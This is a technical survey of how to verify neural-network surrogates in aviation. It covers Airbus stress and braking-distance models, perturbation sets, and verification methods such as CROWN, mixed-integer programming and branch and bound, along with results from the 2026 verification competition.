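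The same thing happens with any linear law whose terms cancel. If r(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and every input can vary by a fraction p, the largest possible change is

p · (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|).

A tolerance of the same percentage allows only p · |w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ|. This equals the largest physical change in the output when all the terms have the same sign. Otherwise the physical change can exceed the tolerance, by a factor of 100/20 = 5 in the example. Airbus uses 5% for both the inputs and the larger outputs, so any stress above 10 that results from opposing loads could have this problem. Cancellation seems likely in a real structure, where one load often relieves another.

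Engineers should therefore test the reference simulation against the requirement before they test the model. A full search may take too long if the simulation is slow, but they can do a partial check. Whenever an attack finds an input x′ at which the network breaks the tolerance, they can run the simulation at x and x′. If the simulated stress changes by about as much as the network's prediction, the network is right and the requirement is wrong. If the simulated stress hardly changes, the network is at fault. Ducoffe and colleagues found violations at about 44% of the test points for two of their networks, and two simulation runs per violation would show how many were the model's errors.

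Conversely, if the simulation exceeds the tolerance somewhere and the network provably stays within it, the network's output varies too little there, like that of the constant stress model in the first section.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by letting the permitted output vary with the input. In the linear example, they could require f(a, b) to stay within 1 of 3a − 2b. This requirement allows a prediction of 25 at the shifted loads and rules out a network that still predicts 20. One of the competition's benchmarks has this form, requiring a network that steers a taxiing aircraft to stay within a given margin of a linear model. Nine tools settled all 60 properties, proving 59 and refuting one. The designers had to pass the inputs through to the output layer because the older format could not relate outputs to inputs directly. For a stress surrogate, engineers would first have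 to establish how far the simulation departs from its linear approximation and add that to the margin.

### Perturbation sizes and sensor error budgets

The perturbation set should contain the input errors that can occur in service. A sensor's error budget lists the sources of these errors, with a limit for each. Suppose a load sensor has a calibration error of up to 2 kilonewtons, drift of up to 1 and rounding of up to 0.5. In the worst case these add up to 3.5 kilonewtons. Engineers often combine them as a root sum of squares instead, which gives about 2.3, because independent errors rarely peak together. The smaller range is fine for a statistical claim, but a proof over it does not cover the case where all three errors are large at once.

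A flat 5% range would fit this sensor badly. At a load of 100 it allows an error of 5, which is more than the sensor can produce. At a load of 10 it allows only 0.5, a seventh of the real worst case, and at a load of zero it allows no error. A range defined as a fixed amount plus a percentage would usually be more accurate.

Normalisation can distort the range further. Engineers usually rescale inputs before training, often by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. If loads average 100 with a spread of 20, a load of 140 becomes 2.0. Varying that by 5% gives 1.9 to 2.1, which corresponds to a load of 138 to 142, a variation of about 1.4% either way. A load of 100 becomes zero and doesn't vary at all. Airbus's networks take normalised loads, so anyone relying on the 5% figure would need to know how Airbus normalised them. It is safer to write the set in physical units and convert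 it afterwards.

Errors also come in patterns. A box-shaped perturbation set, in which each input varies independently, includes the case where a is 5% too high and b is 5% too low. But if one amplifier serves both sensors and its gain is wrong by 5%, both readings are off in the same direction. The linear law then gives 3 · 21 − 2 · 21 = 21, a change of 1, which is exactly what the tolerance allows. The same law fails by a factor of five or passes, depending on which errors the hardware can make. To express this, engineers can write

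x′ = x + Ee

where e is a short list of physical errors, such as one gain error per amplifier, and the matrix E gives the effect of each error on each input. This is only one more linear layer in front of the network, so existing verifiers can handle it. It would also suit the bearing-life networks, where a single bias affects all of one sensor's readings in the window.

None of the published cases above derives its sizes from an error budget. Collins chose a spread of sizes for a benchmark, and Airbus matched the input percentage to the output percentage. The power-grid benchmark's designers adjusted both the perturbation and the permitted violation according to whether a simple gradient attack could easily break the property. They acknowledge that the perturbations do not exactly match physical laws. The best tool in 2026 proved 62 of the benchmark's 69 properties and refuted 6. Because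 the designers had tuned the problems to resist an attack, this high share of proofs cannot be used to estimate how often a grid model would be reliable in operation.

### Braking distance and one-sided safety

For a braking distance, the direction of the error matters more than its size. If the model predicts too short a distance, the crew may land on a runway where they cannot stop. If it predicts too long a distance, they may go around or divert unnecessarily, which wastes time and fuel. Crews also learn to ignore a system that always overestimates, but overestimates are still much less serious than an overrun. A symmetric tolerance allows equal error in both directions, so the requirement here is the one-sided f(x) ≥ r(x).

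*A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* (Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta, 2020) proposes avoiding underestimates by simply adding a constant to every prediction. The constant is the trained network's largest underestimate of the reference on a fresh calibration set. Suppose the network's predictions are 12, 8 and 30 metres too short on three calibration runs and 5 metres too long on a fourth. Adding 30 metres to each means that none is too short on the calibration set, but the fourth is now 35 metres too long.

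The shifted model can still be short on some new input. Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta therefore call a surrogate (1 − ε)-safe if

P(f(X) ≥ r(X)) ≥ 1 − ε

where X is a random input from a stated distribution. A second number, δ, is the chance that the calibration sample was so unlucky that the guarantee is false. The shift depends on the calibration data, so one can't simply treat the same data as an independent test of the shifted model. They solved this by proving a bound that holds for all possible shifts at once. The proof assumes nothing about the network or the reference, only that the samples are independent draws from the stated distribution.

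Such a guarantee follows from a short calculation. Suppose the shifted model's predictions are still too short for more than a fraction ε of inputs. Then the calibration set cannot have contained any input from the worst fraction ε, because any such input would have required a larger shift. The chance that n independent samples all miss that fraction is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this bound equal to δ, with n = 181,000 and δ at one in a billion, gives an ε of about 1.1 in 10,000.

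Airbus's industrial test used 544,000 training samples and 181,000 calibration samples. Ducoffe's 2022 slides report that the unshifted networks were accurate, with mean squared errors of 5.3 and 5.7, but underestimated the distance in more than half of cases. After shifting, the guaranteed ε was at most 4 in 10,000 with a δ of one in a billion, and the underestimation rate on separate test data was at most 1 in 100,000. The published guarantee is looser than the short calculation because it covers every shift, including those that leave some errors in the calibration set.

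The mean squared error rose to between 94 and 142, so the typical error grew about four- or fivefold. The team got the best of these results by training a network with an estimate of the future shift in the loss, which discourages the rare large underestimates that make a big shift necessary.

The one-in-a-billion figure covers only the risk of an unlucky calibration sample, not the chance of an overrun. The figure that matters on landing is ε, which is an average over the chosen distribution. If icy runways made up 1 in 5,000 inputs, the model could underestimate the distance on every one of them and still meet an ε of 4 in 10,000. Ducoffe notes that the choice of distribution therefore matters, and that authorities want the analysis to cover more than the expected operating conditions. Separate guarantees for dry, wet and icy runways would be more informative than a single one for all landings.

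### Overestimation with certainty

To remove ε altogether, one needs to know something about the reference between the points at which anyone has run it. Monotonicity supplies this. Braking distance increases with speed, and one can define the other inputs so that it increases with them too. Divide the operating domain into cells, and let a be the corner of a cell with the lowest values and b the corner with the highest. If the network is also monotone, and f(a) ≥ r(b), then for every x in the cell

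f(x) ≥ f(a) ≥ r(b) ≥ r(x).

One comparison per cell therefore proves the property for every input in that cell. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe used this idea in 2021 to train monotone networks that provably overestimate. Such a network was much less accurate than an ordinary one, with a root-mean-square error of 445.7 against 3.3 in Ducoffe's slides. Adding 300 to all the training distances gave an error of 302.6, but that alone proves nothing between the training points. Much of the monotone network's error comes from the cells, because its prediction at a cell's easiest corner must be at least the distance needed at the hardest. Smaller cells reduce this error but need more runs of the reference.

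Overestimation is also not enough by itself, because a model that overestimates every distance could still predict a shorter one when a brake gets worse. A crew comparing the two situations would then draw the wrong conclusion. Adding a constant to every prediction does not fix this, because the difference between any two predictions stays the same. Checking the gradient is not an option for inputs that take only a few separate values, such as the state of a brake.

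Vidot (2022), in *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, developed a method for such cases and applied it to braking distance. The method divides the input space into parts and calculates lower and upper bounds on the share of the space where monotonicity fails. The analysis took less than ten hours on a laptop, according to Ducoffe. The bounds are more useful than a plain "refuted" because engineers can see whether the fault affects a small or large part of the domain. But the share is measured by volume, and landings are not spread evenly over the input space, so a fault in 1% of the space could affect many landings or none.

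## How limits on a network's output are proved

Once engineers have written a requirement as a formula, a verifier looks for the largest output the network can produce over the perturbation set, or at least for a number that this output cannot exceed. Five methods do most of this work. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how they differ:

y = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b)

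The nominal input is a = b = 0, where y = 0. In the perturbation set, a and b each vary between −1 and 1. Because y is never negative, the stability requirement |y − 0| ≤ τ reduces to an upper limit, y ≤ τ.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in the calculation with a range. Both a and b lie in [−1, 1], so a + b lies in [−2, 2], and so does a − b. Applying ReLU leaves each hidden unit in [0, 2]. Adding the two ranges gives

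0 ≤ y ≤ 2 + 2 = 4.

This bound is valid but too high. ReLU(a + b) reaches 2 only when b = 1, and ReLU(a − b) reaches 2 only when b = −1. Interval arithmetic does not account for the input that the two units share, so it adds two values that cannot occur together. The crude proof in the first section had the same flaw.

The ranges for a + b and a − b are exact. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* points out that the first layer's ranges are always exact if the inputs vary independently, so the error enters only in later layers. The method's great advantage is that it takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

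### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps the inputs in the formula, so that shared inputs can cancel. The best-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced. It replaces each ReLU with one straight line that lies above it and another that lies below it. If z can range from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the lowest possible line above the ReLU joins its two end points:

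ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

On [−2, 2] this is z/2 + 1. Applying it to both hidden units gives

y ≤ (a + b)/2 + 1 + (a − b)/2 + 1 = a + 2 ≤ 3.

The b terms cancel, which removes half of the interval method's error. The remaining error comes from the lines used to bound the hidden units. At a = 1 and b = 0, both hidden units receive 1 and return 1, but the line gives an upper limit of 1.5 for each, so the bound is 3 although the actual output is 2.

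Every straight line above the ReLU on [−2, 2] lies on or above z/2 + 1, so no method that bounds the two ReLUs separately can prove a bound below 3. A constraint that links the two ReLUs can give a tighter bound. For every a and b in the set, ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b) ≤ a + 1, so y ≤ 2. Constraints like this are called cutting planes, and some verifiers search for them automatically.

In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and works back. At each layer, it replaces each hidden unit with its upper line if the unit's weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative, until only the inputs remain. The resulting linear function is largest when each input is at whichever end of its range raises the function. For a + 2, this means a = 1, and b makes no difference.

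The lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1, and the choice can matter a lot. The first section's network, f(x) = 3 · max(x, 0) − 4 · max(x − 1, 0), shows this for loads between 0.5 and 1.5. The first ReLU is always on there, so it equals x. The second has a negative weight, so an upper limit on f needs a lower line:

f(x) ≤ 3x − 4α(x − 1)

The upper limit is 4.5 with α = 0 and 3.5 with α = 1. With α = 0.75 the x terms cancel and the limit is 3. The upper line for the second ReLU gives f(x) ≥ x + 1 ≥ 1.5, so the output stays between 1.5 and 3. It can therefore differ from the nominal output of 3 by at most 1.5, which is the true worst case. Interval arithmetic could only prove that the change is at most 3.5, which is not enough to establish a tolerance of 2. A refinement called α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent. It can't improve the limit of 3 in the two-input example,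 because both output weights there are positive and the upper limit doesn't depend on the lower lines.

Linear relaxation can also run forwards, from inputs to outputs. Ducoffe compares the two directions in the 2024 slides. The forward version needs no preparation and takes about as much computation as running the network, but it is less accurate. The backward version needs ranges for the hidden units beforehand. It needs much more computation when a network has very many outputs, but is fast for most engineering models. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2018 that CROWN could bound a network of more than 10,000 hidden units in about a minute on one processor core.

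### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant L limits how steep a function can be:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L × (distance from x to x′)

One way to get a valid L is to multiply the layers' norms. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so the product needs no extra factor for it.

In the example, the first layer turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). The squared length of the result is (a + b)² + (a − b)² = 2(a² + b²), so this layer stretches every vector by √2. The output layer adds its two inputs, and its norm is also √2. The product is 2. The farthest points in the set are the corners, at a distance of √2, and therefore

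y ≤ 2 × √2 ≈ 2.83.

This bound is slightly better than the one from linear relaxation, but only because the network is so small. Zhang and colleagues warn that bounds from weight norms can be very loose, since they don't account for how ReLU behaves. Each layer stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying the norms assumes that the direction one layer stretches most feeds into the direction the next layer stretches most.

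For a plain sum of ReLUs like this one, L has an exact formula. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, use the fact that L is the length of the longest vector one can make by adding some of the hidden units' weight vectors. Here those vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each has length √2, and their sum, (2, 0), has length 2. So L = 2 is exact, and 2.83 is too high because it multiplies L by √2, the distance to the corner (1, 1). The function has slope 2 only along a, where the edge of the set is 1 away. Towards the corner, the slope is only √2, so the output there is √2 × √2 = 2.

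If we instead measure distance by the largest change in any single input, the exact L is again 2, the distance is now 1, and the bound is exactly 2. But multiplying the layer norms for this kind of distance gives 2 × 2 = 4, no better than interval arithmetic. A Lipschitz bound that is quick to compute can thus depend heavily on the choice of distance, and a good one needs an exact constant that is hard to compute. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved that deciding whether L reaches a given value is NP-complete even for these sums of ReLUs.

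A Lipschitz constant for the whole network applies to every nominal input, while interval arithmetic and linear relaxation must be repeated at each test point.

### Mixed-integer programming

The three methods so far are sound but incomplete, whereas mixed-integer programming is complete. (Ducoffe and colleagues use the terms this way when they describe their own method, but swap them in their survey of earlier work.)

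A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable δ that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. When z lies in [−2, 2], the equation h = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ 2δ,  h ≤ z + 2(1 − δ).

If δ = 0, these constraints make h zero and require z to be at most zero. If δ = 1, they make h equal to z and require z to be at least zero. The two hidden units have four combinations, and in each one y is a linear function:

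| a + b | a − b | y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | a + b | 2, at (1, 1) |
| Off | On | a − b | 2, at (1, −1) |
| On | On | 2a | 2, wherever a = 1 |

The true maximum is therefore 2.

A solver normally starts by letting each δ take any value between 0 and 1, rather than going through every combination. This makes the problem an ordinary linear program. The largest h the constraints then allow is z/2 + 1, at δ = (z + 2)/4. This is the same as CROWN's upper line, so the solver's first limit is 3. It reaches 2 only by fixing some δ at 0 or 1.

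Verifiers usually check whether a violation exists instead of computing the maximum, because the check can take less work. In the example, one adds the constraint y > 2.5, and the solver finds that no solution exists. For Airbus's stress model, Ducoffe and colleagues gave each of the 81 outputs one variable for breaking its upper limit and one for its lower limit, and required at least one of these 162 variables to equal 1. Any solution is a set of loads that breaks the tolerance. If none exists, the model is stable at that test point.

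The encoding works for any network built from linear pieces. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) applies it to networks for power systems and describes how to extend it to regression. The encoding does not represent smooth functions such as sines exactly, so a power-grid model that includes them needs lines that bound them and a search that narrows their ranges.

### Branch and bound

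Branch and bound divides the perturbation set into cases and applies a bound that is quick to compute to each. If the bound proves that a case meets the tolerance, that case is finished. Otherwise, the method splits it again. Mixed-integer solvers also search this way, but specialised verifiers use fast linear relaxation instead of a general-purpose solver.

In the example, linear relaxation gives a bound of 3 for the whole set, so the first step is to split the set by the sign of a + b.

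- **If a + b ≤ 0**, the first ReLU is zero. The upper line for the other gives y ≤ (a − b)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, and this case needs no further split.
- **If a + b ≥ 0**, the first ReLU equals a + b. The bound is y ≤ (a + b) + (a − b)/2 + 1, which is still 3 at a = b = 1. The method therefore splits on the sign of a − b.
  - **If a − b ≤ 0**, then y = a + b ≤ 2.
  - **If a − b ≥ 0**, then y = 2a ≤ 2.

The three cases together prove that y ≤ 2, and the input (1, 1) gives y = 2, so the bound is exact. The mixed-integer program has four on-off combinations, but linear relaxation settled two of them at once when a + b was negative. This saving makes the method practical on large networks, where one good bound can rule out an enormous number of combinations.

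Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges can also help prove a limit. If b lies in a slice of width w, interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 2 + w. With four slices of width 0.5, the limit is 2.5 in each, so interval arithmetic alone proves a tolerance of 2.5. Splitting works well for two inputs but badly for many. Halving the range of each of the 216 loads in Airbus's stress model would create 2²¹⁶ boxes. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small networks and ReLUs on larger ones.

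### An attack on the same network

The standard gradient attack is projected gradient descent. It climbs the gradient from a chosen starting point, and after each step it moves any input that has left its range back to the nearest limit.

If the attack starts at a = −0.5 and b = 0, then a + b and a − b both equal −0.5, so both ReLUs are off and the gradient is zero. The attack therefore never moves, and the worst case it finds is 0.

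From a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the first ReLU is on and the output rises equally fast in both inputs. With steps of 0.2 in each input, the attack goes through these points:

| a | b | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Both ReLUs are off in a quarter of the perturbation set. An attack from any point strictly outside that quarter reaches 2 if its steps are small enough, so ten random starts would all fail only about once in a million tries. An attack from the nominal input (0, 0) would usually not move either, because software usually treats the slope of ReLU at zero as zero. In a real network, nobody knows how large the flat or misleading regions are, and one can't convert the number of failed attacks into a probability that the model is stable.

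Attacking a regression model also requires deciding which direction of error to look for, because the output may go too high or too low. Ducoffe and colleagues attack each of the 81 stresses separately and look for a violation in either direction.

The next table compares all the methods at two tolerances. The property is true at a tolerance of 2.5, but only the exact methods prove it. It is false at 1.5, but the first attack misses the violation.

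| Method | Result | Tolerance 2.5 | Tolerance 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | y ≤ 4 | No answer | No answer |
| Linear relaxation | y ≤ 3 | No answer | No answer |
| Lipschitz bound | y ≤ 2.83 | No answer | No answer |
| Mixed-integer programming | Maximum is 2 | Proved | Refuted |
| Branch and bound | Maximum is 2 | Proved | Refuted |
| Attack from (−0.5, 0) | Found 0 | No answer | No answer |
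| Attack from (0.1, 0.5) | Found 2 | No answer | Refuted |

### Why exact verification is hard

The number of on-off combinations doubles with each added hidden unit. Airbus's stress networks have two hidden layers of 165 units each, which allows up to 2³³⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁹. Search methods can often avoid checking most of them, but complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that any method can always do so.

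Deciding whether a ReLU network's output can exceed a given limit is NP-complete. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in earlier proofs of this result. A problem is in the class NP if one can check a proposed solution quickly, and it is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. For a ReLU network, one can check a proposed solution quickly if it includes the on-off state of every ReLU. With those states fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can decide whether some input produces those states and an output above the limit.

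To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, one can build a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3SAT, has many true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "p or q or r". It asks whether some assignment satisfies every condition at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it fails. A network that adds up these expressions counts the satisfied conditions. Its output can reach the total number of conditions only if the puzzle has a solution. A few extra units are necessary to rule out in-between inputs such as 0.5, which could otherwise satisfy conditions by cheating. A fast verifier for all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

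Sälzer and Lange showed that verification is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that it remains hard for every input region that has an interior, so the difficulty comes from the ReLU layer and not from a particular choice of perturbation set.

Exact proofs are easier for networks with few inputs. A layer of 100 ReLUs has 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable on-off combinations, but with two inputs each unit switches along a straight line, and 100 lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions, which a program could check one by one. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the general growth rate. With n units in each hidden layer, d inputs and ℓ layers counting the output layer,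 the number of regions is at most of the order of n^((ℓ − 1)d). The paper also proves that checking regions one by one is close to the best possible guaranteed method, if a standard conjecture about 3SAT holds. An exact proof is therefore much more realistic for a braking-distance model with a handful of inputs than for a stress model with 216.

The same paper shows that approximating the maximum to within any constant factor is also NP-hard. Unless every NP problem has a fast solution, no fast method can guarantee a bound within, say, ten times the true worst case on every network. Fast methods can give tight bounds on many networks, but the engineer has to check whether the bound is tight for each one.

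These are worst-case results. In practice, many ReLUs stay on or stay off across the whole perturbation set, so a verifier can replace each with its input z or with zero. Only ReLUs that could be either on or off within the set need a case split. The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes 100 networks that encode 3SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all 100 within the time limit.

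### Why bounds loosen with depth and perturbation size

The two-input network outputs 1 at the nominal input a = 0.5, b = 0. Each input can vary within a radius r of its nominal value. The table shows the largest true increase in output and the upper bounds that two methods give on it.

| Radius r | True increase | Linear relaxation | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
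| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.75 | 4 |

Up to a radius of 0.25, neither ReLU can switch off, so the network is linear throughout the set and linear relaxation is exact. Beyond that radius, each ReLU can be on or off, depending on the input. The upper line rises further above the ReLU as the range of z widens on both sides of zero, so the excess grows. Doubling the radius from 0.5 to 1 doubles the true increase but triples the excess, from 0.25 to 0.75.

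Depth makes the problem worse because each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's. Suppose every layer turns (p, q) into (p + q, p − q), with biases large enough to keep all the ReLUs on. Two consecutive layers give (2p, 2q) plus constants, which doubles the width of the true range, but interval arithmetic doubles the computed width at every layer. After ten layers, the true range is 32 times as wide as at the start, and the computed range is 1,024 times as wide.

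Linear relaxation would be exact on that network because every ReLU is on. In ordinary networks some ReLUs are uncertain, and the upper line for each of these adds a little slack. The slack widens the ranges that reach the next layer, which leaves more ReLUs uncertain there and adds more slack.

Loose bounds slow down exact methods too. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* measured this on a classifier of handwritten digits by changing only the starting bounds on the hidden units. Starting from ranges calculated over the perturbation set, the solver explored about 2 cases per image and took 0.08 seconds on average. When it started from looser ranges, calculated over all valid images, the averages rose to about 650 cases and 56 seconds.

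Tight bounds take time to compute, so interval arithmetic was used first, and slower linear programs were used only for the ReLUs that were still uncertain. This cut the average time for computing bounds from 7.7 seconds to 3.4 without weakening the result.

### What the tools could do in 2026

Thirteen tools competed in the main track of the 2026 verification competition, which had 3,373 properties in 24 equally weighted benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools again combined linear relaxation on graphics processors with branch and bound. The table shows the top four tools and a simple baseline. Eight of the thirteen tools gave some wrong answers or failed to supply a required counterexample, and the counts exclude these cases.

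| Tool | Place | Score (of 2,400) | Settled | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344 | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,279 | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,814 | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,726 | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665 | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 |

Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

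SuperSimple shows how many properties can be settled without branch and bound. It runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of them settles the property. It refuted about 85% as many properties as the winner but proved only 27% as many. Attacks are therefore good at finding the violations that these tools can find, and most of the extra computation goes into proofs. The comparison somewhat understates what CROWN can prove, because several image benchmarks excluded properties that it could easily prove.

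α,β-CROWN's 94% success rate is partly due to one benchmark of small sentence classifiers, which supplies almost a third of the properties and which the tool solved completely. Without that benchmark, the rate is 91%. The developers also chose their tools' settings for the competition, and the organisers aim for less tuning in future years. An engineer with a new model and default settings should expect a lower success rate.

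How hard a network is to verify depends much more on the perturbation set and the number of uncertain ReLUs than on the network's size. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of them let only a single pixel vary. In another benchmark, a drone controller's network had just 275 parameters and six inputs, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties in the roughly 30 seconds allowed for each.

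The competition's hardest certified-training models are image classifiers, not regression models. Certified training adjusts a network's weights to lower the proved bound as well as the ordinary error. Before the competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, who proposed the benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The "radius" column gives the largest change in a pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

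| Image dataset | Radius | Standard network: timeouts | Wide network: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs (5%) timed out. Widening the network roughly doubled the timeout rate in two of the three rows. The rates were lower at the larger CIFAR-10 radius, but each network was trained for its own radius, so this does not contradict the earlier point about perturbation size. The networks trained for 8/255 also classify far fewer images correctly, about 57%, compared with 84% or 85% for those trained for the smaller radius.

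For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 properties from these runs, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. Because the set includes so many difficult cases, these results are more useful for comparing tools than for predicting how much of an ordinary test set a tool would settle.

The regression benchmarks were easier for the leading tools, but the choice of method still mattered. Nine tools settled every property of the network that steers a taxiing aircraft. SuperSimple, which uses linear relaxation alone, proved 14 of the 59 true properties and left the other 45 unresolved. On the power-grid networks, α,β-CROWN left one of the 69 properties unresolved, Vibecheck three, NeuralSAT 21 and PyRAT 29. If a tool returns no answer on such a model, trying a stronger verifier may be easier than retraining the model or loosening the tolerance.

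## An aircraft stress model tested, attacked and verified

Ducoffe and colleagues ran a gradient attack, a linear relaxation and an exact solver on the same 1,000 test points of Airbus's neural network for predicting aircraft stress from loads. The three methods disagreed on very few points, but the network failed its stability requirement on almost half of the 1,000.

### The model and the test

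Maintenance programmes usually assume that every aircraft in a fleet has been flown in a similar and fairly demanding way, so some aircraft get new parts earlier than they need them. Tailoring the schedule to one aircraft requires knowing the stresses that its own flights have caused. O'Higgins, Graham and Daverschot presented machine learning as a way to predict those stresses in *Machine Learning Application on Aircraft Fatigue Stress Predictions*.

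The network has 216 inputs, 81 outputs, two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units each, and about 77,000 weights and biases. Ducoffe and colleagues trained five versions for 2 to 10,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). All were research prototypes, less mature than the models Airbus was preparing for use. The 1,000 test points follow the same distribution as the training data. At each point, every load may vary by 5%, and the two-zone tolerance applies.

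The test first attacks the points with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Points that survive the attack go to CROWN, and those that CROWN leaves undecided go to a mixed-integer solver with a limit of 300 seconds per point. No point reached that limit. The paper gives full counts for two of the five models.

| | 2-epoch model | 500-epoch model |
|---|---|---|
| Points the attack refuted | 442 | 448 |
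| Points CROWN proved stable | 554 | 529 |
| Points left for the exact solver, all proved stable | 4 | 23 |
| Time for the attack | 10.7 s | 11.5 s |
| Time for CROWN | 1.96 s | 1.9 s |
| Time for the exact solver | 3.91 s | 307 s |
| Total | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Exact solver alone on all 1,000 points | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The sequence was 16 times as fast as the exact solver alone on the 2-epoch model and about 3 times as fast on the 500-epoch model. On the 2-epoch model, the attack accounts for nearly all of the gain, since running it before the solver without CROWN took 19.8 seconds. The solver is slow at finding violations, and needed roughly 260 seconds for the 442 unstable points that the attack refuted in under 11 seconds. On the 500-epoch model, leaving out CROWN raised the total from 320 to 580 seconds, and leaving out the attack raised it to 827.

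Eighteen minutes on a laptop-class processor is short enough that Airbus could have used the exact solver for all 1,000 points. The time saved by the sequence matters more for larger jobs. At the same speeds, a million test points on the 500-epoch model would take almost 13 days with the solver alone and under 4 days with the sequence.

### A small gap and a large failure rate

If Airbus had stopped after the attack and CROWN, 0.4% of points would have been undecided on one model and 2.3% on the other. The exact solver proved all of these points stable, so the attack had missed no violations. For both models, it would have been correct to report every point where the attack found no violation as stable, but nobody could have known that without the solver.

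These figures measure disagreement at only one tolerance, and a tolerance of 3% or 8% might have left more or fewer points undecided. Ducoffe and colleagues published verdicts but not the sizes of the output changes, so the gap in stress between the worst case found and the bound proved at each point is unknown.

The methods probably agreed because the perturbation sets are small. If few ReLUs switch on or off when the loads move by 5%, the network is almost linear within each set, and on a linear function both CROWN and a gradient attack with enough steps are exact. Longer training seems to weaken this effect. The exact solver took about 1 second per remaining point on the 2-epoch model and 13 seconds on the 500-epoch model, and Ducoffe and colleagues note that more epochs made the incomplete method less effective. They also expect that a model trained for stability might need stronger attacks,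 so this study does not show that the exact solver is unnecessary in general.

The choice of method made little difference for an engineer deciding whether to accept either model. Each method proved between 53% and 56% of the points stable. No better verifier could have raised that share, because the other points have actual counterexamples.

A point fails if even one stress is outside its band, so the failure rate of about 45% could result from rare failures in individual outputs. If the outputs failed independently and equally often, a failure rate of 0.7% per output would fail 44% of points. But when Ducoffe and colleagues attacked every output of the 50-epoch model 2,000 times, twice per test point, they found some outputs much more vulnerable than others. Almost all violations occurred at predicted stresses above 10, where the percentage tolerance applies.

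Some of the failures may come from the requirement itself, because the true stress can change by more than 5% when loads partly cancel. The effect of training is consistent with this. If most of the violations came from a poor fit, 500 epochs of training should have removed many of them, but the count went from 442 to 448. Ducoffe and colleagues conclude that stability has to be part of the training objective, and that Airbus should look into whether looser limits are feasible. Engineers should check the counterexamples against the simulation before any retraining, because a model trained to meet a requirement that the physics violates will become less accurate.

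### Why random sampling was weak evidence

Before Airbus had formal methods, it assessed the model's stability by drawing random inputs around each test point and running the model on them. Ducoffe and colleagues describe this as partial and computationally demanding, given the number of inputs that vary.

Suppose an engineer draws n random inputs from a perturbation set and none breaks the tolerance. As in the braking-distance calculation, a violating share p of the set would escape all n draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

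p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 10,000 samples contain no violations, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.03% of the set is in violation. *Missing data as data* attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives a formula that also works for other confidence levels.

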